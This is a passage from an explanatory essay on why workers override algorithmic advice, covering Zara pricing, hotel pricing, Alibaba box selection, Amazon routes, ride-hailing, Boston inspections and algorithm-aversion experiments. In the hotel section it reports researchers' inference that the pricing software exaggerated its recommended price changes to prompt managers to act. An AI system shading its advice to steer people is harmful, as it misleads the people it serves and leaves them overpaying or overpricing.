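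The data also don't show how much any override cost, because Zara did not randomly block overrides as Zalando did. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. That is good evidence that it improved on the old process, but not that every later override lost money.

### Two changes to Zara's screens

In summer 2011, Zara added a revenue score to its managers' screens to persuade them to think about revenue instead of stock. The score is the revenue from the clearance sale as a percentage of the initial stock's value at regular-season prices, so a country that takes €400,000 from stock once priced at €1 million scores 40. Adherence to the algorithm's prices in franchise countries did not change significantly compared with countries where Zara owned the shops.

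A manager can't learn much from a score of 40 without knowing whether it is good. In summer 2012, Zara also began showing managers their own scores from the same week of the previous year. This time, adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the other countries. Adherence is unlikely to have risen just because managers were reminded to use the software, since the first change would have reminded them too.

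Zara changed every manager's screen at once, so the comparison is not an experiment. The managers of Zara's own shops, who served as the comparison group, had helped to design the changes. If they also became more willing to follow the software, the true effect on franchises was larger than 9.5 points.

The effect also varied with franchise managers' previous adherence. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of managers who had adhered least and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had adhered most. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca interpret this as a larger effect on the managers who most needed it. Some of the difference may be chance, because people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to have figures closer to average in the next.

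Adherence and the revenue score were both higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but better collections, stronger demand or managers' growing experience could also explain a rise over three years. The study therefore supports the claim that a meaningful comparison on the screen raised adherence, but provides much weaker evidence of how much it raised revenue. Even after both changes, managers accepted fewer than 70% of recommendations on average.

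### Hotel managers who leave the price alone

At Zara, managers often cut prices that the software advised keeping. Hotel managers made the opposite mistake in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023). They mostly kept their old prices even though their software repeatedly recommended new ones.

The data covered about 14 months at nine European hotels, eight of them at resorts. The hotels were family businesses with around 50 rooms each, and they paid an outside company for price recommendations. For a given room and arrival date, the recommendation changed about every seven days, but the manager changed the price only about every 35 days. The old price stayed until the manager changed it, so a manager who was too busy to act rejected the new recommendation by default.

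When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation exactly about 84% of the time. That rose to about 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. This could be automation bias, but it could also be a reasonable way to save time, because accepting a recommendation took one click while entering a different price meant opening another screen. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from Wagner's university, the University of Salzburg, attributes the difficulty to the volume of recommendations.

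These managers had useful local knowledge. A manager might know, for example, that the hotel's chef was away. To estimate what such knowledge was worth, Garcia and colleagues divided the change in the best price into three independent parts, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The algorithm has information about $x$. The manager can learn $y$ by paying attention to the price and $z$ by thinking harder about it, but both take effort. The hotel's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual price and the best one. If it never changes its prices, the expected loss is proportional to

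$$\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_z^2,$$

where each term is the variance of one part. If the algorithm sets the price and does so honestly, it removes the first term. The share of the loss that the hotel avoids is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_z^2}.$$

This share is about 31% in the estimates for all nine hotels together, although the paper's text gives it as less than 20%. In either case, the managers could in principle have learned much more about the best price than the algorithm could.

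The hotel managers rarely used their extra knowledge. In separate estimates for each hotel, their decisions avoided only about 1–3% of the loss from never changing a price. Full automation would have avoided 4–36%, even without that knowledge. About 80% of the improvement would come from changing prices more often. Both ranges are percentages of the loss from wrong prices, not of revenue.

Garcia and colleagues also conclude that the company exaggerated its recommendations to get managers to act. When managers entered their own price, a 1% change in the recommendation went with a price change of only about 0.72%, so they seemed to expect some exaggeration and correct for it. Managers enter their own price mainly when they disagree with the recommendation. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the algorithm inflated price changes by a factor of about 1.2.

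Suppose the algorithm's information implies that a room's price should rise from €100 to €110, but the company recommends €112. A manager who expects exaggeration reads this as €110. If the company had recommended €110, she would have read it as about €108 and been less likely to change the price. So the company has a reason to keep exaggerating even though the manager isn't fooled. But if she clicks to accept €112, the room is €2 too expensive.

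This explanation depends on the model. The researchers had no access to the algorithm and could not observe the best price, so they inferred the exaggeration from how managers responded. They assumed that managers knew, on average, how much the company exaggerated. Managers who preferred to stay near the old price could also have followed the recommendations only partway, though Garcia and colleagues argue that a simpler model would not explain why managers copied large changes so readily. The long gaps between price changes are much better established because they appear directly in the hotels' records.

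The estimated gains from automation also differ a lot between hotels. At the hotel with the smallest gain, nearly all the variation in the best price came from things only the manager could find out, so a manager with enough time to review her prices could do far better than the algorithm.

As a compromise, some pricing companies let their algorithms change prices automatically within an agreed range and require approval only for recommendations outside it. This would make the small changes that managers ignore, but the largest ones would still need approval. In the hotels' data, even when a recommendation had moved by more than 10%, managers changed the price on only about one day in eight.

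## Warehouse workers who choose a different box

Unlike a hotel manager, who could reject a new price by doing nothing, a warehouse packer who rejects the software's choice of box has to fetch another one. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers at Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to an earlier abstract of the study, they typically switched to a larger box, which added to packing time, material costs and environmental harm. The warehouses were part of the operations of Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm, where one of the four researchers worked.

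### Fitting an order into a box

Warehouses typically use 8 to 12 sizes of box, according to an interview in SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication. For each order, the software chooses a size and works out how the items will fit. It then shows the packer which box to use and in what sequence to pack the items.

Suppose a customer orders a board game (30 × 20 × 5 cm), a boxed teapot (20 × 20 × 10 cm) and a tin of tea (20 × 10 × 10 cm). Together they take up 9 litres, and they would fit in either of two boxes the warehouse stocks.

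| | Smaller box | Larger box |
|---|---|---|
| Inside dimensions | 31 × 21 × 16 cm | 36 × 31 × 16 cm |
| Share of volume filled | 86% | 50% |
| Cardboard, without flaps | 0.30 m² | 0.44 m² |

Software that minimises unused volume prescribes the smaller box. It might tell the packer to lay the game flat, put the teapot on top of it at one end and slide the tin into the 11 cm gap, where it fits only crosswise. If she starts with the tin and lays it lengthwise, the teapot won't fit beside it and would stick out of the box if she put it on top, so she has to take the tin out and start again. In the larger box, the teapot fits beside the tin whichever way the tin lies.

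The software's task gets harder quickly as orders grow. Three items allow up to 1,296 combinations of sequence and orientation, and six allow almost 34 million, before counting where in the box each item could go. In *Solving a New 3D Bin Packing Problem with Deep Reinforcement Learning Method*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied a related problem at Cainiao, in which the box has no fixed size. They showed that it is NP-hard, which means no known method quickly finds the best packing for every large order. By choosing a better sequence, their software reduced the surface area of the packaging by about 5% compared with a simpler rule. A warehouse gets a saving like this only if the packer follows the sequence.

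Smaller boxes also cost less to send, because parcel carriers charge by a package's dimensions as well as its weight. But an algorithm based only on volume would prescribe the smaller box even if fitting everything in took the packer ten minutes.

### Two reasons for changing the box

Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of override. In an information deviation, the worker has a better solution because she knows something the software doesn't. In a complexity deviation, she is unwilling or unable to pack the order exactly as prescribed, or uses her discretion not to.

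Soft items are one source of information deviations. If the software treats a down jacket as a rigid block, the packer may be able to squash it into a much smaller box. The software can also have the wrong measurements. If the teapot's carton is 13 cm high, not 10, the order won't fit in the smaller box, and the packer is right to take a larger one.

Sun and colleagues report both kinds of deviation. In general, the two leave different patterns in a warehouse's records. Information deviations should depend on particular items. If packers change the box for nearly every order that contains the teapot, however simple the rest of the order, its recorded measurements are probably wrong. Complexity deviations should depend more on the whole order, and become more common as the number of items rises and the spare room shrinks. The direction of the change also helps to distinguish them. A packer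 who fits everything into a smaller box either had information the software lacked or found a fit it had missed, since a difficult packing gives her no reason to choose a tighter box. A switch to a larger box is harder to interpret, because either a wrong measurement or a difficult packing could cause it.

Some orders fall under both headings. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), an account from one researcher's business school, describes packages as complex if they contain many items or unusually shaped ones. A frying pan, for example, is awkward to pack. But if the software stores only the pan's length, width and height, it counts the space beside the handle as full, while the packer can see that a small item would fit there.

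A general dislike of algorithms seems a less likely reason for the complexity deviations. UCLA Anderson Review describes another experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, in which people worked more productively when an algorithm seemed to have assigned their tasks. But they were collecting goods from shelves, so the experiment doesn't rule out a specific dislike of being told how to fill a box.

Sun and colleagues say that the overrides increased packing time. Records of past packages are weak evidence for this, because packers are more likely to change the box for difficult orders, which would take longer in any box. If information deviations really are better solutions, the harm probably came mostly from complexity deviations.

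### Prescribing the larger box in advance

Zalando tested what would happen if it blocked its managers' overrides, whereas at Alibaba the researchers tried to make overrides unnecessary. They used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box. For these packages, the new software prescribed a larger box from the start, though workers could still change it.

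Sun and colleagues tested the new software by randomly assigning orders to it or to Alibaba's original software. The experiment ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and included 757 workers and 782,360 packages.

Among the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time with the original software and 23.8% with the new one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

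The predictions were useful but often wrong. Under the original software, workers switched to a larger box for only 29.5% of the packages that the new software would have targeted, though this was about five times the rate of overrides of any kind across all packages.

The fall in switching is weaker evidence of an improvement than it looks. A worker who would have used the larger box anyway no longer counts as switching once the software prescribes it, even if she packs the order the same way. A worker who goes back to the smaller box doesn't count either, because the figure includes only switches to larger boxes. Packing time is a better measure because counting the same choice differently can't reduce it.

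The two results together also suggest where the time went. For every 100 targeted packages, the new software led to 5.7 fewer switches and saved as much time as it takes to pack 4.5 average ones. If the whole saving came from avoided switches, each switch must have cost

$$\frac{4.5}{5.7} \approx 0.79$$

of the time needed for an average targeted package. That is possible if the packer nearly finishes filling the smaller box, finds that the last item won't go in and has to begin again. But some of the saving may have come from workers who would have managed the tight fit and were simply quicker with more room.

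Across the whole warehouse, the saving was much smaller than 4.5%. If workers overrode the software for 5.8% of all packages and switched to a larger box for 29.5% of the targeted ones, the targeted packages were at most about a fifth of the total. So the new software cut total packing time by roughly 1% at most, unless the targeted packages took far longer to pack than the others. That could still save a lot of money for a company that ships as many parcels as Alibaba.

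Workers also continued to take an even larger box than prescribed for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages. Perhaps the boxes prescribed after the adjustment were still too tight, or some workers habitually took a bigger box than they needed. A bigger adjustment would help in the first case but waste cardboard in the second.

### The cost of the extra space

Neither the switching rate nor the packing time includes the cost of larger boxes. Prescribing the larger box uses no extra cardboard if the worker would have switched to it anyway, and it may save her a failed attempt. But if she would have fitted the order into the smaller box, the customer receives a parcel with more empty space.

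Whether the change is worth making therefore depends on the probability of a switch, $p$. Let $L$ be the labour cost of a failed attempt and $B$ the extra cost of the larger box, including delivery. Ignoring any time saved by workers who would have managed the tight fit, it pays to prescribe the larger box if

$$pL > (1-p)B, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

Suppose a failed attempt takes a minute and labour costs $6 an hour, so $L$ is 10 cents. If the larger box costs 2 cents more, the company should prescribe it whenever the probability of a switch is above 17%. The average targeted package has a probability of 29.5%, so it would qualify. If the larger box costs 5 cents more, the threshold rises to 33% and the average targeted package no longer qualifies, so the company would have to target fewer packages.

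Two accounts from Washington University in St. Louis, both written before the paper's publication, disagree about the material cost. Miller reports that it might rise, but by less than the savings from fewer delays, and that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year. The university's *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing time* (2020) puts the saving at more than $3 million and says that the algorithm also reduces material costs. Miller's version fits better with software that prescribes larger boxes. Material costs could still fall if, for example, workers who switched had been taking boxes two or three sizes too big, the new software led them to use only the next size up, and this saved more cardboard than the company lost by giving larger boxes to workers who would have managed with the smaller one.

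Alibaba also has reasons besides price to limit packaging material. *Some of Cainiao's Most Important Work Starts 11.12*, an article on the company's news site, Alizila, describes a company-wide campaign to improve packaging and recycling and reduce waste. A larger box makes that goal harder to reach even when it saves money.

### Did Alibaba learn from its workers?

The new software uses only part of what packers know. It predicts switches to larger boxes, so a packer who knows that a soft jacket would fit in a smaller box still has to override the software every time. The company could record which products are soft and have the software treat them as compressible.

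Prescribing a larger box is also a poor way to deal with a wrong measurement. The software may correctly predict that packers will change the box for orders with the teapot, but the company would do better to measure the carton again. The software could then choose the right box for every order that contains the teapot, including those that would still fit in the smaller box if packed slightly differently.

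Alibaba therefore seems mainly to have allowed for how hard its instructions were to follow. That can still correct a real fault in the software, because a tight fit takes almost anyone longer to pack and the company pays for the time. A packer who takes a larger box may be accounting for something the software's objective leaves out, as the supermarket managers did when they moved orders to quieter days. Whether the larger box is the better choice depends on its price and the delivery charge, which she may not know. If her bosses judge her only on speed, she has little reason to consider either.

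In *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty*, Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati (2021) give a more general argument for such allowances. In their model, people sometimes can't tell which of several situations they are in. If each situation calls for a different action, they may stop to check or choose the wrong one. A plan that would be best if people followed it perfectly can then do worse than a simpler plan that they are less likely to get wrong. In a warehouse, telling packers always to use the large box might work better than giving them a more precise set of box choices that they often confuse. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* also treats how a recommendation affects the person who receives it as part of the design problem.

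But software fitted to packers' behaviour, like the rule that copied the supermarket managers' ordering, can preserve bad habits. Once it prescribes the larger box, the company no longer finds out whether workers could have used the smaller one. If workers became more skilled or the company corrected its measurements, the software would still prescribe boxes that were larger than necessary. Alibaba could check for this by keeping the original instructions for a small random sample of targeted packages.

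### An easier packing in the same box

Sometimes the software could make an order easier to pack without using a larger box. The teapot order fits in the smaller box in at least two ways. The packer can put the game at the bottom, or start with the teapot in a corner, put the tin beside it and lay the game on top. Software that considers only volume does not distinguish between them.

*Towards Effective Human-AI Teams* (2019) studied people packing objects into a two-dimensional container and found that they tended to place large objects first and in the corners. They had stronger preferences about the order of objects than about their position, so packers may especially dislike instructions that begin with a small item.

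Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, asked people which packings they found easier to understand. In the main experiment, 73 participants (after exclusions) saw pairs of diagrams showing seven to nine items packed into four to six containers. Both solutions in a pair packed the same total size. People preferred solutions that resembled the result of a simple step-by-step packing rule, and they preferred diagrams that showed items and containers in order of size. They also tended to prefer containers with simple contents, such as a few items that nearly filled the space. Pegler and colleagues suggest that software could use these features to choose between equally good solutions.

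This would use no extra cardboard, but the evidence that it would help a packer is indirect. The participants judged diagrams on a screen rather than packing real objects, and differences in complexity did not consistently affect how quickly they answered. Alibaba could learn more by again randomizing targeted packages, giving some an easier arrangement in the original box and others a larger box. An easier arrangement would not help if an order had a wrong measurement, because the items would not fit in the original box however the worker packed them.

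## Drivers and inspectors who choose their own route

Software usually plans the order in which a van driver delivers parcels. The simplest approach is to find the shortest loop from the depot through every address and back, which is known as the travelling salesman problem. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, point out that software can solve this problem exactly for a typical van with 100 to 200 stops. A driver is therefore unlikely to find a shorter route than good software, so one who improves on the plan probably knows something that isn't on the map.

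### When the longer route is quicker

Suppose a driver has parcels for a shopping street and a housing estate. The shortest route goes to the shops first and is 6 km long, which takes 18 minutes at 20 km/h. But lorries fill the loading bay outside the shops until ten o'clock, so she would have to park round the corner and walk for an extra 10 minutes. If she visits the estate first, one-way streets lengthen the route to 8 km, which takes 24 minutes. But the bay is free by the time she reaches the shops, so she saves four minutes overall.

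Customers' habits can matter as much as parking. If a customer is out on half of all mornings, and coming back later takes 12 minutes, return trips add an average of six minutes to each morning visit. A shop may accept deliveries only before noon. A locked gate can put two neighbouring houses ten minutes apart by road.

A company could record most of these facts, and software that minimised total time would then choose the longer route itself. A skip blocking the lane this morning would be harder to record. The driver may also want to finish near her home.

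### The Amazon challenge

In March 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a competition for software that could reproduce experienced drivers' routes. Amazon said in its announcement that drivers often deviated from its computed routes because they knew about traffic, parking and which stops went well together. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that 229 teams entered.

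Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, describe a dataset of 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. Teams developed their methods on 6,112 routes, and the organisers tested them on the other 3,072. The data include the order in which each driver made deliveries, the packages for each stop, any delivery windows, and the average travel time between every pair of stops. The average route used for development had 148 stops and took 8.1 hours, 3.6 driving and 4.5 serving customers, so a plan that shortens only the driving leaves more than half of that time unchanged.

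The organisers scored each entry by how closely its sequence of stops matched the driver's. They multiplied two measures of the difference, one based on the stops' positions in the two sequences and another that also included travel times between stops. A perfect match scored zero. Cook and his colleagues won the $100,000 first prize with a score of 0.0248, and the runners-up scored 0.0353. Cook's team later improved its method and tested it on 1,107 of the published routes. The table shows how each addition brought the predictions closer to the drivers' routes.

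| Predicted route | Score |
|---|---|
| Stops in random order | 0.915 |
| Quickest route | 0.070 |
| Quickest route that finishes each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| The same, with rules for the order of zones | 0.020 |
| The same, with the driver's actual order of zones | 0.005 |

The zones are small planning areas that Amazon draws, and each route had about 20 of them with roughly seven stops each. To predict their order, Cook and colleagues found the past route from the same depot that shared the most zones with the new one, and followed its order where they could. They also noticed patterns in the zones' labels. For example, one driver went through zones 1, 2 and 3 of row D, then 3, 2 and 1 of row C. Another entry, *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023), also ordered the zones before the stops, and reversed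 some sequences so that stops with more packages came earlier.

Delivery windows hardly helped to predict the drivers' routes. Cook and colleagues estimate that the drivers missed 647 windows on the 1,107 routes, while computed routes that ignored the windows would have missed 667 to 695. Adding the windows to the best set of rules made its predictions worse.

It is unclear how much of this the software learned from the drivers. Amazon had given them computed routes to start from, which are not in the published data. Drivers may have finished one zone at a time because Amazon's routes were planned that way, or because of how the warehouse loaded the van. Cook and colleagues think the overall shape of the routes probably came from Amazon's algorithms and the local changes from the drivers. In that case, the winning entry learned mostly about Amazon's planning, since nearly all its improvement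 came from the zones. The researchers found too few repeated stops and streets to extract rules about individual places, so the entry probably captured least about details such as a particular loading bay, which drivers know and the challenge was meant to capture.

### Is a driver's route a good one?

Cook and colleagues calculated that the drivers' routes took 12.9% more travel time than the quickest possible routes, a difference of about 23 minutes. Over roughly 147 stops, that is nine to ten seconds per stop. A driver could easily save that much time if her order of stops made it easier to park or to find each parcel in the van.

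The data can't show whether a driver saved time by avoiding a traffic jam or a full loading bay, because the times at each stop are Amazon's planned times and the travel times are averages from past trips. The drivers also weren't necessarily responsible for all of the extra 23 minutes, since some of it may already have been in Amazon's plan. Finishing each zone before starting the next accounts for about six minutes.

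Amazon rated the routes using measures of drivers' experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, and the organisers tested entries only against highly rated ones, which is some reason to think these routes were worth copying. But Amazon did not publish its formula, and a route might rate highly because the driver was quick at the door, even if she visited the stops in a poor order. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the challenge for leaving out the cost of a route, and gives an example in which a sequence similar to Amazon's would cut travel time from 177 minutes to 174.5. An entry could therefore score well by copying a driver's inefficiencies as well as her knowledge.

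In 2021, *Learn Global and Optimize Local* described the difference between planned and driven routes as an open research question, because researchers could rarely get the data. To measure the effect of drivers' changes, a company would need to record the planned route, the driven route and the actual time at every stop. It could then ask drivers to follow the plan exactly on randomly chosen days, and compare their hours and failed deliveries with those on other days.

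### Ride-hailing drivers who stay where they are

A ride-hailing driver without a passenger can wait wherever she likes, unlike a van driver, who has to visit every address on her list. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a large Asian platform that introduced software to recommend where idle drivers should go. They used surveys and detailed records of drivers' tasks to find out why drivers often resisted the advice.

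Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time, or when other drivers were doing something else. They tended to imitate one another most when they were uncertain. Drivers with more experience, or with good results from the software, imitated others less and followed the software more.

A driver can have good reason to ignore such advice. *Algorithm Aversion* notes that algorithms that prioritize the whole system can conflict with their users' interests. Suppose ten drivers are waiting at a station where eight passengers want rides, and two more passengers are in a suburb with no drivers. Each ride earns a driver $10, and driving to the suburb costs $3 in fuel. If the platform sends two drivers there, all ten passengers get a ride, but those two drivers earn $7 each after fuel while the other eight earn $10.

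| | Everyone stays | Two drivers go |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 8 | 10 |
| Average earnings of a driver who stays | $8 | $10 |
| Earnings of a driver who goes | – | $7 |
| All drivers' earnings | $80 | $94 |

The drivers as a group gain $14, but each of the two who go would have expected to earn more by staying. Refusing is sensible for them even if they trust the software's forecast, but it costs the other drivers money and leaves two passengers without a ride. A $2 bonus would change a driver's mind, because she would then earn $9 by going, slightly more than the $8.89 she could expect if she stayed and only the other driver went.

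Refusing because of past experience is harder to judge. Suppose a driver has a 40% chance of finding a passenger in the suburb on any one visit. There is about a one-in-six chance that she finds two passengers or fewer in ten visits, in which case she might reasonably conclude that the suburb isn't worth visiting. The platform can draw on many drivers' visits, so it is less likely to make this mistake. But she knows things that the platform may not, such as that she wants to go home in half an hour and lives in the other direction.

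Other drivers' choices can be misleading too. Drivers who all stay at the station may know that a train is about to arrive, but they also compete for the same passengers, so a crowd of them can be a reason to leave. The fact that drivers ignored the advice in these situations does not show what they lost by doing so.

The platform can also lose rides by assuming that drivers will obey. *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty* (2024) reports that methods for repositioning drivers typically make this assumption. If half of the drivers refuse, a platform that needs two in the suburb should ask roughly four to go, although sometimes all four will go and two will have made the trip for nothing.

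### Restaurant inspectors in Boston

Boston's inspectors aim to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but don't have time to, so it matters which ones they choose. In an earlier study, *Crowdsourcing City Government*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016) estimated that inspections would be 30–50% more productive if the city used the best algorithms from a public competition to choose restaurants.

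*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes a pilot in which the city tested two algorithms in February and March 2016. One ranked restaurants by their average number of past health code violations. The other used machine learning and added data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants in their neighbourhood in the order they intended to visit them. The city then gave each inspector a list that mixed her own top choices with those of the two algorithms, in random order, and asked her to work down it. It told inspectors that the additions came from data but did not mention algorithms, so a dislike of algorithms is unlikely to explain what followed.

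The researchers counted a minor violation as one point, a critical one as two and one that risked food-borne illness as five. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked in the top 20 averaged 6.8 points, and those that only one of the algorithms had ranked there averaged about five points more. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one, though the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

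But inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had chosen, compared with 27% of those that only the complex algorithm had chosen and 29% of those that only the simple one had. These percentages give a rough idea of how much of the gain the city obtained. Among restaurants chosen by only one method, about a quarter of the inspectors' visits were to the algorithms' choices, so they found an average of about 8.1 points per visit. The average would have been about 8.9 if they had visited the same share of each group, and about 11.8 if they had visited only the algorithms' choices.

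By this estimate, the inspectors obtained about three-fifths of the gain that the mixed list offered, and a quarter of what the algorithms might have achieved alone. The draft's conclusion that the better predictions did not improve decisions therefore seems too strong. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), says more cautiously in its abstract that the improvements did not "fully translate" into better decisions. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited, which nobody knows. The comparison may also be unfair to the inspectors' judgement, because the city had asked where they intended to go, not where they expected to find the most violations.

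### Was it too far to go?

The inspectors' most common explanation was that the recommendations ignored distance. This was a good reason to visit the restaurants in a different order, since the list was random and following it would have meant criss-crossing the neighbourhood all day. But it doesn't explain why inspectors skipped the algorithms' choices so much more often than their own.

Glaeser and colleagues found that the next restaurant inspectors visited was often farther away than one the algorithms had picked. This isn't conclusive, because the nearest stop is not always the best next stop on a day's route. An inspector might pass a restaurant in the morning because she plans to visit it on her way back.

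The difference in violations was also large enough to justify a fairly long journey. Suppose an inspection takes an hour and the next restaurant on the inspector's own list is 10 minutes away. She would find 6.8 points in 70 minutes. At that rate, a restaurant with 11.8 points would be worth a journey of about an hour, and few restaurants in a single Boston neighbourhood can be that far away.

Kim and colleagues checked whether inspectors were serving the city's other aims. The restaurants that inspectors favoured had gone slightly longer without an inspection, 181 days on average compared with 165 and 153 for the two algorithms' choices, but chance could explain the difference. There was little evidence that inspectors were better at finding serious violations or that they targeted more popular restaurants. The researchers accept that inspectors partly had other aims in mind, but found that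 the inspectors did not do substantially better on those aims overall.

Fairness might be a better reason to override these rankings. In an earlier version of the study, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) found that the algorithms were more likely than inspectors to choose restaurants with ethnic cuisine. Past violations can also reflect a strict inspector rather than a dirty kitchen, and an algorithm trained on them would then keep sending inspectors back to the same places. Inspectors who worried about this would have been right to hesitate, though there is no sign that it was their main reason for overriding the rankings.

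### What they knew and who paid for the journey

The inspectors seem to have relied partly on rules of thumb, such as expecting more violations at older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. The city's records predicted violations better. An inspector's knowledge is more useful when it concerns something recent or specific. One manager told the researchers that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches, because they get busier and are more likely to fall behind on hygiene. A van driver's knowledge of a loading bay is also specific, and she can test it every time she parks there. A ride-hailing driver knows her own costs best, but she has seen only a small part of what the platform can observe about where passengers wait.

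The three groups also have different reasons to care about the result. A quick route is good for both Amazon and its driver if she can go home when the van is empty. If finishing early only gets her more parcels the next day, she has less reason to look for a quick route. A ride-hailing driver pays for the fuel and gives up her own time to reach a place that the platform wants covered, so her refusal may mean that the platform is offering too little. Boston's inspectors have some personal reason to find dirty restaurants early, because later complaints would bring them extra work without extra pay. But most of the benefit goes to diners, who won't know that an inspector skipped the restaurant.

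## Why people reject good recommendations

Boston's inspectors may have skipped restaurants the algorithms recommended inspecting because they wanted to avoid the travel, because they trusted their own judgment about which kitchens were dirty, or because they liked to plan their own day. Workplace records rarely separate these reasons. In a laboratory, researchers can give people the same data as the algorithm, so that nobody has local knowledge, and pay them only for accuracy. Anyone who rejects the better forecast under those conditions is making a mistake.

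### Betting on a model or on oneself

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments of this kind for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which shares its main title with the later study of ride-hailing drivers. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They saw real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted how successful each had been, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information.

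The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the student's true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results. A third made forecasts and also saw the model's, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then had ten more students to forecast. They had to choose in advance whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for all ten, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

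Participants in every group would have earned more by using the model's forecasts than their own, with an overall average of $1.78 compared with $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them.

In two further experiments, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to bet on it, though the effect was smaller. The published test statistics imply that the correlation between having seen both sets of forecasts and betting on oneself was about 0.38 in the first experiment and about 0.15 in the larger airline experiment, which had 1,036 participants. In the smaller airline experiment, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen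 the model do better. Seeing a model perform may therefore put people off less when it is much more accurate than they are, although the airline experiments also differed in other ways, such as paying for only one forecast.

In another experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. As before, seeing the model perform made people less willing to use it, but they seemed more willing to choose it over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. The researchers suggest that aversion may be strongest among people whose own forecasts the algorithm would replace, a group that includes most demand planners.

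### What people learned from the errors

After choosing, participants in the first experiment estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. The table compares their estimates with the actual rates, calculated from the average bonuses.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
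| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen no forecasts expected far too much of the model. Those who watched it forecast lowered their estimates a lot but were still too optimistic, so they were right to lose confidence in it. However, they mistakenly remained even more optimistic about themselves.

Participants did learn something from their own errors. Those who saw only their own forecasts cut their estimate of themselves by about ten percentage points. But people who saw both forecasters rated the model slightly above themselves, and across the five experiments people who had watched the model still usually bet on the human. Most participants who were equally confident in the two also chose the human. A belief that the model is worse therefore can't be the whole explanation. (Since people gave these answers after choosing,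 some may also have shaded them to justify their choice.)

Retail planners made larger corrections after errors by an AI system than after identical errors by a traditional model. They may have been disappointed in the same way.

Another of the five experiments varied how hard it was to earn the bonus. Participants who only had to come within 20 percentiles were less likely to choose the model than those who faced stricter payment rules. The easy target made them more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model. Similarly, convenience-store managers overrode the software mostly on products that seemed easy to forecast.

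Participants in these experiments could not have information that the model lacked, so the results provide little evidence about a merchant who has just spoken to a supplier. Participants also had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or reject them, whereas most employees can adjust the software's forecast.

### Permission to make small changes

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants chose between using their own forecasts and an imperfect model's, and some were allowed to modify the model's forecasts if they chose it. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and choosing it made their forecasts more accurate.

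Participants liked the model almost as much when they could change its forecasts only slightly as when they could change them more, which suggests that they wanted some control over the outcome but cared little about the amount. Participants who could change the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

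The figures from the first admissions experiment help to explain why letting people make small changes to a model's forecasts does little harm to accuracy. The model's average error was 22.1 percentiles, while that of participants' own forecasts was 26.6. If people could move each of the model's forecasts by up to five percentiles, someone who always moved them the full five in the wrong direction would have an average error of 27.1. That is barely worse than if she had used her own forecasts, and most people would do much better.

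*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* reports a German economic experiment that repeated the 2018 study and also found that aversion fell significantly when people could change the algorithm's results, even if only by a few per cent.

A firm that wants its staff to use better forecasts might want to let them make small adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 companies, which found that many did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer errors. But allowing small adjustments works by making people willing to accept the algorithm, and does little to add their knowledge to the forecast. For example, a planner who expects a festival to sell 30 extra crates can't enter that number if the software lets her add only five.

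### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

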